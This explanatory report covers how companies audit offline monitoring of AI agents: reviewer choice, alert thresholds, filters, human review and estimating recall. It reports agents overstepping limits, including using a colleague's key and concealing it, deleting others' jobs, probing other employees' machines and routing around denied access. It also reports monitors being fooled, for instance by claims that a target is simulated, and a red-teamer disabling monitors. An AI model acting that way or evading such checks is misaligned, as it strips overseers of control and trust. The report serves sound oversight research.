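A weaker second reviewer can be the better one to add if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose reviewer A misses 20% of harmful runs and the company can add one of two other reviewers.

| Second reviewer | Its own miss rate | Correlation with A's misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar strong model | 20% | 0.7 | 15% |
| A weaker, less similar model | 40% | 0.1 | 10% |

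The correlations are invented, so a company would have to measure them for its own reviewers. It can give both reviewers the same set of runs that people have already confirmed to be harmful and count how many both miss. The set should include runs by the company's current agents, since a reviewer may be lenient only towards its own model.

Changing what the reviewer reads can also make its mistakes more independent. Two models from different developers may both accept an agent's repeated claim that its target is simulated. In the Mythos 5 replay, the Opus 4.8 monitor detected the attack when the agent's reasoning was hidden from it. Replacing Opus 4.8 with a model similarly prone to accepting the agent's claims would not have exposed the attack.

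A sensible default for most companies is to have the strongest model they can afford read each selected run in a fresh conversation, and to add a less similar model where a miss would do the most harm. In the earlier example of a million runs, the high-risk group of 20,000 contains 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If the misses are independent, having reviewer B read that whole group would find about 11 harmful runs that A missed. Having B read a random 5% of all runs instead would take two and a half times as many readings and find fewer than one. Having B read a small random share is still worthwhile, because it may reveal a kind of harm that A never flags and the risk rules don't cover.

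If the logs are too sensitive to send to another developer, the company can run a reviewer model with downloadable weights on its own machines. It should also record the exact version of both the agent and the reviewer with every verdict. Companies often move their agents to a newer model without changing the reviewer, and the new model may be the same one the reviewer already uses.

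## Setting alert thresholds and organising human review

A monitor can flag far more runs than people can review, even when its error rate looks tiny. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs in a quarter, and 10 of those runs are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate checks every run.

- Harmful runs flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless runs flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

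Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. At 50 human reviews a week, reading all 10,000 flags would take about 200 weeks, and reviewers would see a harmful run roughly once every five months. The next 10,000 flags arrive after 13 weeks, by which time reviewers can read only 650. If they pick those at random, they will read 0.6 harmful runs on average, so the audit catches about 6% of harmful runs even though the monitor flags 90% of them.

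### Choosing the threshold

Many monitors give each run a suspicion score, and the company chooses the threshold score at which a run is flagged. The table shows four thresholds for the same 10 million runs, with invented error rates. The last column assumes people read 650 flagged runs chosen at random, or all of them if there are fewer.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Harmful runs flagged | Harmful runs people read |
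|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 100,000 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 1,006 | 6 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 0.001% | 103 | 3 | 3 |

The loosest threshold flags the most harmful runs, but reviewers end up reading the fewest of them. The 0.01% row does best because its queue is close to what the reviewers can get through.

If reviewers start with the highest scores instead of picking at random, the exact threshold matters much less. A team that can review 650 runs will read the same ones whether the company flags 1,000 runs or 100,000, so its review capacity determines the cutoff. This requires finely graded scores, because a monitor that rates runs from 1 to 5 may give thousands of them the top score, and reviewers would then have to pick among those at random.

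A threshold set by the review budget also rises as the company runs more agents. If traffic doubles and people still read 650 runs, they may skip a run they would have read last quarter. Anthropic's staff reviewed about 50 trajectories a week in April 2026, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the same figure four months later. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal agent use. Unless it has also added reviewers, either the new traffic must raise very few flags or the filter must now discard more of them.

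The number of reviews is a spending decision. Reading all 10,000 flags within the quarter would take 770 reviews a week, which is about 11 full-time people if each review takes half an hour. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the harm. If p is the chance that a flagged run is harmful, L is the loss the company avoids by finding it, and c is the cost of a review, the review pays for itself when:

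p > c/L

With a review cost of $50 and an avoidable loss of $1 million, any run with more than a one in 20,000 chance of being harmful is worth reading. The chance for runs in the unfiltered queue is one in 1,100, well above that threshold. If the avoidable loss is only $10,000, the chance has to be above one in 200, so the company needs a better monitor or a filter. The same formula supports setting a lower threshold for agents that can delete backups or make payments than for agents that can only read documents.

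Figures in Anthropic's April risk update show what a company can gain by accepting more flags. Anthropic compared two versions of the monitor that reads both prompts and replies, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that reasoned first.

| What the monitor read | Flagged without reasoning first | Flagged after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |
| 69 test runs in which Mythos Preview achieved a side objective | 70% | 93% |
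| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

The reasoning version flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. It caught many more of the constructed attacks but one fewer of the real transcripts. Seven real transcripts are too few to conclude that it is worse on real cases. But a company that tuned its threshold only on constructed attacks could end up with a review queue three times as long without catching much more of the careless behaviour its agents actually show.

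### Filtering the flags and what it costs

When the review queue is too long, the usual solution is to add a filter, often another model, that checks the monitor's flags before people see them. Suppose the filter discards 95% of the mistaken flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones, and people recognise 80% of the harmful runs they read.

| Stage | Harmful runs left | Harmless runs left |
|---|---|---|
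| All runs | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| After the monitor | 9 | 10,000 |
| After the filter | 8.1 | 500 |
| After human review | 6.5 | Few, if reviewers are careful |

People now have about 508 flags to read, which takes ten weeks and fits within the quarter. The price is lower recall, because the recall of the whole pipeline is the product of the recall at each stage:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648

The process catches about 65% of harmful runs. Of every 10, the monitor misses 1, the filter discards 0.9 and human reviewers miss 1.6. Raising human recall from 80% to 90% would therefore catch more harmful runs than raising the monitor's from 90% to 95%.

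When the recall figures for each stage are multiplied together, each figure has to be measured on the runs that reach that stage. A filter that keeps 90% of blatant attacks may keep far fewer of the ambiguous runs that barely crossed the monitor's threshold. Anthropic tested only one of its two filters, using five attack transcripts. It also regularly changes the filters without checking how each change affects recall, so the pipeline's overall recall in a given month is unknown.

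Filters that remove common sources of false positives need care. If most mistaken flags involve agents copying files from storage, a rule that discards such flags will shorten the queue greatly, but it will also discard the billing agent's run, which used an ordinary copy command with an unusual key. A filter is safer when it checks something the monitor didn't, such as the list of credentials issued to the agent. A filter that only rereads the same log will probably be misled by the same false explanations as the monitor.

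### What reaches people at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published monitoring figures for its internal coding agents in March 2026. Its monitor covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic and had processed tens of millions of trajectories over five months. Tarre reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

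A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50 human reviews. If the monitor checked 20 million trajectories, one in 20,000 produced such an alert. Anthropic's 1% is far higher, but it counts single exchanges before any filtering, so comparing the two rates is weak evidence of whose agents behave better.

The absence of top-level alerts is good news, but its strength as evidence depends on the monitor's recall, which OpenAI says it cannot yet measure confidently on real traffic. If the monitor had a 50% chance of catching each scheming run, there would be a 6% chance of no alert after four such runs. If it had a 10% chance of catching each one, there would be a 5% chance of no alert after 28. The monitor got a perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledges that this test was easier for the monitor than real deployments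 in several respects.

OpenAI's monitor classifies each session by category and severity within 30 minutes of its end, and sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within that time. This is fast for a short task, but if an agent does something harmful in the first hour of an eight-hour session, the review may begin more than seven hours after the harm.

Later outside estimates qualify the coverage figure. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a three-week review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They estimated that 99.2% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, compared with 75% to 94% of all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models. The monitor also skipped the points at which an agent condenses its memory to free up space, and METR estimated that it therefore missed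 roughly a tenth of the eligible Codex traffic between May and July. OpenAI staff already knew about the fault and fixed it during the review.

These estimates show how much the choice of traffic matters. They don't show that OpenAI's March figure of 99.9% was wrong when it was published, because they describe a later period and partly different traffic. Coverage multiplies with recall, as the stages of a pipeline do. With 99.2% of Codex traffic eligible and a tenth of that skipped, the monitor would have read about 89%. A pipeline with 65% recall on the traffic it reads would then catch about 58% of all the harm, assuming harm is equally common in the traffic it doesn't read. At 75% coverage, it would catch about 49%.

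By late October, OpenAI had put more automated steps in front of its human responders. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text, and it uses so little compute that a company can run it on almost everything. The layers that need more compute can then examine fewer cases in more depth. If each layer read only what the previous one had flagged, and each had 90% recall, only about 66% of the harmful runs would reach a person. A company can avoid some of this loss by sending a share of traffic straight to the later layers.

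### How people misjudge flags

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and a queue of mostly false alarms encourages them to dismiss harmful runs. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98% of the time in the filtered queue of 508 flags, and 99.9% of the time in the unfiltered queue. A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore almost meaningless, and managers who reward reviewers for clearing the queue quickly encourage the same mistake.

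Fatigue probably makes this worse. People searching for something, such as weapons in luggage, tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Reading an agent's log is a different task from looking at an X-ray image, but a reviewer who has dismissed 60 flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. The company can limit how long anyone reviews flags in one sitting and rotate people between this and other work. It can also mix in runs known to be harmful, which both test reviewers and keep them alert.

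Reviewers cannot read a run of two million tokens in full in half an hour, so they may need to rely on summaries. One part of Anthropic's pipeline gives a researcher around 30 transcript summaries a week. Because a summary can omit something important, the reviewer should also read at least the instructions, the flagged action and its result in the log.

Reviewers also disagree when their instructions, or rubric, don't say what counts as harmful. When OpenAI tested new safeguards on its long-running model, it judged all the actions that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. These included the following:

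- The model explored running machines that belonged to its user and, without success, tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. It had no good reason to do either.
- The model ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it took effect.

Low severity fairly describes what happened, but a reviewer who asked what would have happened if the login or the command had worked might rate both incidents much higher. The same agent might succeed next time, so an audit should record actual and possible damage separately. It should also record whether the agent broke a limit and whether it concealed anything. The billing agent would score low on actual damage and higher on possible damage, and the audit would record that it both broke a limit and concealed something.

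The company can test its rubric by having two people separately judge the same flagged runs. It should measure how often they agree on the runs that either person called harmful, because overall agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers read 500 flagged runs and each marks 10 as harmful, but only five runs are marked by both. They agree on 490 of the 500, or 98%. But they agree on only five of the 15 runs that at least one of them marked, so the rubric needs work.

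Flags piled up in Anthropic's review of its training environments. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use during that time. Its reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags, as described earlier, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing one.

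The reviewers were judging whether a training task was flawed or open to cheating, not whether an agent had done harm, and Anthropic doesn't say how many flags they wrongly dismissed. But log reviewers also face a long queue and strongly expect the next flag to be false, so the same remedy makes sense. A reviewer who dismisses a flag should have to give a reason and cite evidence for it from outside the agent's own account. "The agent was in a test environment" is not enough unless a record of the environment confirms it.

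Who can dismiss an alert also matters. The monitor for OpenAI's long-running model can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue the work if the alert was false. Users often know best what they allowed, but they also want the task finished. It is reasonable to let them restart the session, but the alert should stay in the audit, and someone else should check a sample of overridden alerts.

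Some flags will remain unclear even after careful reading. In the billing case, the reviewer would have to ask the colleague whether others were allowed to use the key. Anthropic expects its own investigations to catch blatant misalignment but warns that they may miss subtler forms when the evidence is ambiguous. If reviewers can choose only between "harmful" and "false positive", they will label most unclear flags false positives. They therefore need a third verdict, "unresolved", with a named person responsible for following it up.

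### Feeding verdicts back into the monitor

The company can also use each human verdict as a label to improve its monitor. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), outlines how to build tools for reviewing transcripts. Developers first prepare the log data. They then design a scanner, which searches transcripts for a chosen behaviour, and validate it iteratively. CAISI has used such tools to find agents cheating in its own evaluations. It points evaluators to Inspect Scout, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs.

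An audit of deployed agents can use the same loop. Suppose that reviewers read 500 flags and find that 380 were for agents deleting temporary files they had created. The company could tell the monitor to ignore agents deleting their own files, but it should first test the new instruction by rerunning the monitor on every run that people have already confirmed as harmful. The test could show that the monitor now clears an agent that only *believed* the files were its own, much like the Anthropic agent that apparently meant to delete its own cluster jobs and deleted other people's too. A better instruction would tell the monitor to ignore a deletion only when a record shows that the agent created the files.

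Validation has to happen again after every change, including a change of model. Anthropic routinely updates its filters without measuring the effect on recall, which skips this step. This is understandable, since a shorter review queue is easier to notice than a harmful run that the filters missed.

### After a confirmed finding

Once a reviewer confirms that a run was harmful, the company has to deal with that run and look for others like it. The table shows the main steps for the billing agent.

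| Step | In the billing case |
|---|---|
| Preserve the record | Copy the full run, any sub-agent logs and the storage folder's access log to a place agents can't write to |
| Stop further harm | Replace the colleague's key and remove the customer invoices from the test system |
| Notify those affected | Tell the colleague, the owner of the folder and whoever handles data protection |
| Search for similar runs | Look for other uses of this key, then for runs that used any key not issued to them |
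| Change the sampling | Give runs with mismatched keys their own stratum and a higher rate |

The company should preserve the record first, because later steps can destroy evidence. Replacing the key may overwrite the script where the agent found it, and an automatic deletion rule may remove the log before anyone has finished with it. The company should also save the monitor's score, the filter's decision and the reviewer's notes, to work out later which stage nearly missed the run. Anthropic says that its logs of training runs and most evaluations make later investigation possible "absent tampering", so the company should keep the preserved copy where no agent can change it.

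A company can stop harm quickly once it knows about it. When Anthropic learned that contractors had obtained an API key for its models, it contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, although the access had gone unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI paused all internal access to its long-running model while it built new safeguards. A pause that broad makes sense when the model itself is the cause, because replacing one key wouldn't prevent the next incident.

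The company should tell affected people what the agent reached, even if nothing seems broken. They may hold logs that the company lacks, and they may need to replace passwords or warn their own customers. Legal deadlines can also start when the company learns of a breach. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by its 2026 incidents.

A search for similar runs should begin with those that shared the cause, such as the same misconfigured environment, task template or model version. These runs are the most likely to repeat the problem, even if the agent behaved differently in them. Reviewers can then widen the search to other runs with similar behaviour, as Anthropic did when it extended its own search to 481 million transcripts. The search should go back at least to when the cause first appeared.

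Review should also continue after the fix. OpenAI's monitor caught an agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this and changed the wording. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. For its long-running model, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and replayed a small set of the original environments with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so one clean replay is weak evidence that a problem has gone.

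The finding should also change which runs get reviewed next. Suppose the company finds 400 runs in the past month that used a key nobody had issued to the agent. Reading all of them would take its reviewers eight weeks. The company could instead run the monitor on all 400 at a low threshold and have people read a random 100. If the reviewers found no harmful runs in those 100 and missed nothing, up to about 10 of the 400 could still be harmful.

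Those 100 reviews take two weeks of human time. It is better to take that time from the existing high-risk groups, or to pay for extra reviews, than to cut the random sample. The random sample is the easiest to cut because reviewers rarely find anything in it, but without it the company would be looking mainly for the kind of harm it found last. The company should record the date of each change to its rates and thresholds, since a jump in confirmed harm the following month may only mean that reviewers have started looking in a better place.

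## Measuring how much the audit misses

To judge how much an audit misses, the auditor needs to estimate its recall, the share of harmful runs it finds, over the whole process from the selection of runs to the final human verdict. An audit that confirms 80 harmful runs has missed 10 if there were 90 to find, but 720 if there were 800. Auditors can estimate recall by planting harmful runs, re-reading runs that nobody flagged, or comparing their findings with reports from another source. These methods fail in different ways, so a company that relies on only one can get a badly wrong estimate without noticing.

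### Planting harmful runs

A planted case is a constructed trajectory with a known harmful action, which the auditor adds to the logs to see whether the pipeline catches it. If the pipeline's recall is r, it catches all of n independent planted cases with probability r^n. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest recall at which a perfect score would not be surprising:

r = 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 planted cases, this is about 94%. The table gives the same kind of lower bound for other results.

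| Cases planted | Cases caught | Recall is probably at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 49 | 91% |
| 50 | 50 | 94% |
| 300 | 300 | 99% |

The first row matches Anthropic's April test of its filter, so that test doesn't rule out that the filter discards nearly two thirds of correct flags.

The auditor should add the planted harmful runs to the logs before the company selects runs for review. Suppose the auditor plants 50, and the company reads a random 25% of all runs and recognises 94% of the harmful ones it reads. The company would catch about 12 of the 50. If the auditor instead added them to the runs already selected, the company would catch about 47. That result would be correct for the reading stage but four times too high for the whole audit. Reviewers shouldn't know when a test is under way, and the company needs a private list of the planted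 runs so that it can remove them from its harm statistics.

The main flaw of planted cases is that they measure recall only for similar harm. This mattered in Anthropic's April tests of one monitor, which included cases from a METR researcher who had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

| Test cases | Share the monitor flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
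| Attacks written by a model for METR's exercise | 14 of 15 groups |
| A hard set of benchmark cases | 87% |
| Medium-effort attacks by the METR researcher | 7.5 of 10 strategies |
| The same benchmark cases in transcripts 200,000 tokens longer | 63% |
| The METR researcher's best strategy | About 0% |

An auditor who planted only the first kind would report near-perfect recall. Anthropic's best guess was that the monitor's recall on a single transcript is high for most of the risks a coding agent poses, except deliberate underperformance. That estimate is about what current models are likely to do. Anthropic also said that some strategies could make recall very low if a model knew about them.

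Spreading the planted cases over several kinds of harm tests the pipeline more broadly but gives a weaker result for each kind. If the 50 cases consist of ten each of five kinds, catching all 50 supports a recall of only 74% for any one kind. Spreading them is usually still better, because a pipeline that catches one kind of harm well may miss most of the others. If all the planted cases are of one kind, only half of the real harm resembles it, and the pipeline catches 94% of that half and 20% of the rest, its overall recall is 57%.

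Confirmed harmful runs make good templates for planted cases because they are as long and cluttered as real work. But somebody found those runs, so they are probably easier to catch than the harmful runs nobody has found.

A company can also test its checks on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic trained one to write flawed code only under certain conditions, then ran its usual checks. The pre-release assessment missed the problem, although it had caught the misaligned models in previous exercises of this kind. The monitoring Anthropic uses on deployed models did detect the harmful behaviour.

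### Re-reading runs that nobody flagged

The auditor can have people read a random sample of unflagged runs instead of planting harm. The resulting estimate of missed harm isn't biased towards harms that someone thought of in advance, but it still depends on the readers recognising harm.

In the earlier example of a million runs, the monitor flagged 80 of the 100 harmful ones and left 989,921 runs unflagged. If the re-reading finds no harmful runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound, M, on the number of harmful runs missed, and recall is at least 80/(80 + M).

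| Clean reviews of unflagged runs | Harmful runs that could remain | Recall is at least | Time needed at 50 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 990 | 7% | 14 months |
| 37,000 | 80 | 50% | 14 years |
| 300,000 | 10 | 89% | 115 years |

The last row gives the number of reviews, all finding no harm, needed to show that harm occurs in no more than one in 100,000 unflagged runs. Showing that the audit caught even half of the harm requires reviewing 37,000 unflagged runs and finding no harm in any of them. This monitor left 20 harmful runs unflagged, so a random sample of that size would contain none of them only about 47% of the time.

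Cost is therefore the main flaw of this method. A reviewer model can read far more logs than people can, but if it misses the same harm as the monitor, a clean result is little evidence that the logs contain no harm.

Auditors can make re-reading more productive by sampling separately from the runs that each stage did not pass on. In the earlier example of 10 million runs in a quarter, the filter discarded about 9,500 flags, including 0.9 harmful runs on average. The monitor cleared almost 10 million runs, of which one was harmful. A discarded flag is therefore about 950 times as likely to be harmful as a cleared run. If people read 950 random discards and find no harm, they can conclude that the discards include at most about 30 harmful runs. If they read 950 random cleared runs and find no harm, they can only conclude that the cleared runs include at most about 31,500 harmful ones.

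When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, researchers spent tens of hours rereading transcripts from training and other settings where other Claude models had done the scoring or monitoring. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by text search, or in other ways that didn't depend on the models' scores. They did not see many important misses by the models.

"Not many" does not mean none, and the sample was probably small. If the researchers spent 50 hours at ten minutes per transcript and chose a third of the transcripts at random, they read 100 random transcripts. Even if none of those 100 had shown a problem, the rate of missed problems could still have been 3%. A sample of that size is reasonable for checking for common scoring errors but nearly useless for detecting rare harm.

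### Comparing two sources of reports

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture-recapture. An audit can do the same with two independent sources of reports. If one source finds a harmful runs, another finds b, and m are in both, the estimated total is:

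N = a·b/m

Suppose a monitor finds 80 harmful runs and employees report 20, of which the monitor also found 16. The monitor therefore caught 80% of the runs that employees reported. If we assume it also caught 80% of the harmful runs that employees didn't report, the estimated total is 80/0.8, or 100. Together, the monitor and the employees found 84 runs, which leaves an estimated 16 that neither found.

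This goes wrong if some harmful runs are harder for both sources to detect. In the next example, 100 harmful runs are obvious and 400 are subtle.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by the monitor | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The formula gives 100 × 20/16, or 125 harmful runs. The auditor would conclude that the monitor had caught 80% of the harmful runs when it had caught 20%.

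OpenAI stated that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported. In this extreme case, m equals b, so the formula reduces to N = a and the estimated number of missed runs is zero, however many there really are. Even if the monitor in the table had caught all 20 of the employees' cases, it could still have missed 380 subtle ones.

Treating the employees' reports like planted cases makes more sense. If there were ten reports and the audit caught all of them, its recall would probably be above 74% for the kind of harm employees notice. GovAI rightly objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

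The second source should therefore detect harm differently from the first. Access logs can show that an agent used a borrowed key even when its account of its work is persuasive. Complaints from victims are less dependable, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached about its July findings had not noticed anything.

Anthropic could compare its monitoring with its other sources, including security alerts, reviews of old code and complaints from users. The monitoring pipeline found several cases of dishonesty that nothing else had caught, but it missed the two mass deletions of cluster jobs. To estimate how much the monitoring misses, Anthropic would need to count the cases that each source found and the cases that more than one source found.

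The sources also have to report independently. If employees skip problems the monitor has already flagged, the overlap will be too small and the formula will overstate the harm.

### What companies have disclosed

GovAI's 2026 study, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, concludes that outsiders can't work out how effective Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring is from what the companies have published. To estimate overall recall, an outsider would need to multiply three figures:

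overall recall = share of activity monitored × share of attacks that reach a person × share of those that the person escalates

The calculation assumes that attacks are as common in unmonitored activity as elsewhere. Anthropic made a similar assumption in April when it compared its gaps in coverage to a fixed reduction in recall, because it thought its model was unlikely to exploit the gaps reliably. But the 2026 incidents happened in evaluations, most of which Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover, so harm can occur in a gap even when the agent isn't looking for one.

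GovAI makes five recommendations. The table compares them with some of the figures already public.

| Recommendation | What is public |
|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Anthropic has given sampling rates without traffic volumes. OpenAI gave 99.9% for its internal coding agents |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Anthropic's filter passed 4 of 5 in one small test. OpenAI gave its monitor's score in a sabotage test |
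| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Anthropic's April update has no such figure, and GovAI cites none for OpenAI |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | OpenAI has given times for individual incidents |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Anthropic's tests included seven real transcripts, but most cases were constructed |

GovAI's complaint about the second figure is slightly too strong, since Anthropic did publish the result for five attacks, but five is too few to help much. Even if an outsider knew that a company monitors 90% of its agents' activity and that its reviewers escalate 80% of the attacks they see, learning that 4 of 5 test attacks reached those reviewers would only narrow overall recall to between about 25% and 72%.

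In 2026, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* updated the company's sampling rates, and outside researchers estimated how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. These figures measure only coverage, and a company can review everything its agents do and still miss most of the harm. The *Risk Report* also has a section on tests of Anthropic's offline monitoring, which is the first place to look for a newer figure on how many attacks reach a human reviewer.

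OpenAI's timing for one incident shows why GovAI's fourth recommendation should go further. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to the company's account of an agent that reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reporting only the time to detection would leave out most of the delay before the run ended.

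### Deciding what counts as harmful

Every estimate of recall depends on which runs the auditor counts as harmful. An auditor can fairly easily tell whether an agent used a key that nobody had issued to it, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent knew that it wasn't allowed to. In the billing case, the log shows the agent finding and using a colleague's key, but not whether the agent understood that the key was off limits.

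Between July and September, Anthropic shifted its explanation of its incidents from operational failure towards misalignment, although the transcripts hadn't changed. It reached the second view by rerunning the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence and examining their internal activity, which no company could do for every flagged run. It found several places where Mythos 5 encountered signs that it was really online and wrote that its next step would succeed either way. But Anthropic called the evidence from the model's internal activity weak.

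Changing the definition of what the audit should catch can change recall more than improving the monitor would. Suppose 100 runs caused harm, and the monitor flagged 36 of 40 accidents, 30 of 40 careless acts and 4 of 20 deliberate ones. Recall is 70% if all harmful runs count, but 20% if only the deliberate ones do.

| What the auditor counts | Runs | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm | 100 | 70 | 70% |
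| Careless or deliberate harm | 60 | 34 | 57% |
| Deliberate harm | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Small disagreements between reviewers can also change the estimated recall. If a second reviewer judged ten of the careless runs to be deliberate, and the monitor had flagged eight of those, recall for deliberate harm would double to 40%.

The auditor should therefore base the main recall figure on facts that reviewers can establish from a log, such as whether the agent exceeded its permissions, and record evidence of intent separately. METR rates the agent incidents it collects on one scale for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and another for what it did to avoid detection. Separating the two is sensible, but the word "knowingly" means that reviewers must still judge intent to use the first scale.

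Evidence from outside the transcript can settle some cases. Casar had asked Anthropic for such evidence, and later objected that the request was meant to rule out exactly this kind of model, one that could reason its way past its own correct conclusion.

Published rates of misconduct also count only the cases that were detected. In April, Anthropic said that fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single model replies), or one in 500,000, involved dishonesty about reckless actions or attempts to make them harder to notice. If the automated pipeline behind that figure caught 10% of such cases, the true rate could be as high as one in 50,000. If each run had 100 completions and at most one such case, up to one run in 500 would be affected.

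Recall measured on accidental misconduct may also be higher than recall against an agent that hides what it does, which is the kind AI control research plans for. Rein thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and points out that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs. Recall measured today may therefore overestimate recall on later models. Monitors can also miss misconduct that an agent doesn't hide. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents, yet its offline monitor would have missed one of the three it was tested on.

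### Who can check from outside

To measure recall, an outsider needs access to the logs, the monitor's settings and the people who run the monitor. METR has had some of this access at several companies, but the depth has varied widely.

METR's closest look at Anthropic's monitoring was the three-week exercise that supplied some of the test attacks described earlier. The researcher played a misbehaving model and, according to METR, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the models of the time would find this very hard, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, and because the most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks.

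That is a good argument as long as monitors read the reasoning and the model has to work out a plan itself. It is less convincing if the model already knows the weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection relied to a significant extent on keeping them obscure.

METR ran a similarly in-depth exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research from July 21 to August 11. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the team had access to the company's code and the monitor's prompts and settings, interviewed about a dozen staff, and found new vulnerabilities. The resulting 61-page report stayed inside OpenAI. It focused mainly on how much agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring, rather than on measuring recall.

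METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's written arguments and agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

That evidence has the same limit as an audit with no findings, because it covers only incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August. The break-in happened before the public release, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

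A later review had even less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Such a review can find a bad argument but not a harmful run that Anthropic missed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

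Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. A company can also have a good reason to redact a review of its monitoring, since a published list of weaknesses might end up in a future model's training data. Readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

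METR's inquiry into Anthropic's 2026 incidents has broader terms. Under the agreement that Anthropic described in September, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. They would help measure what Anthropic's searches missed if they included how many transcripts METR reviewed that those searches had passed over, how it chose them, and whether any contained a fifth incident.
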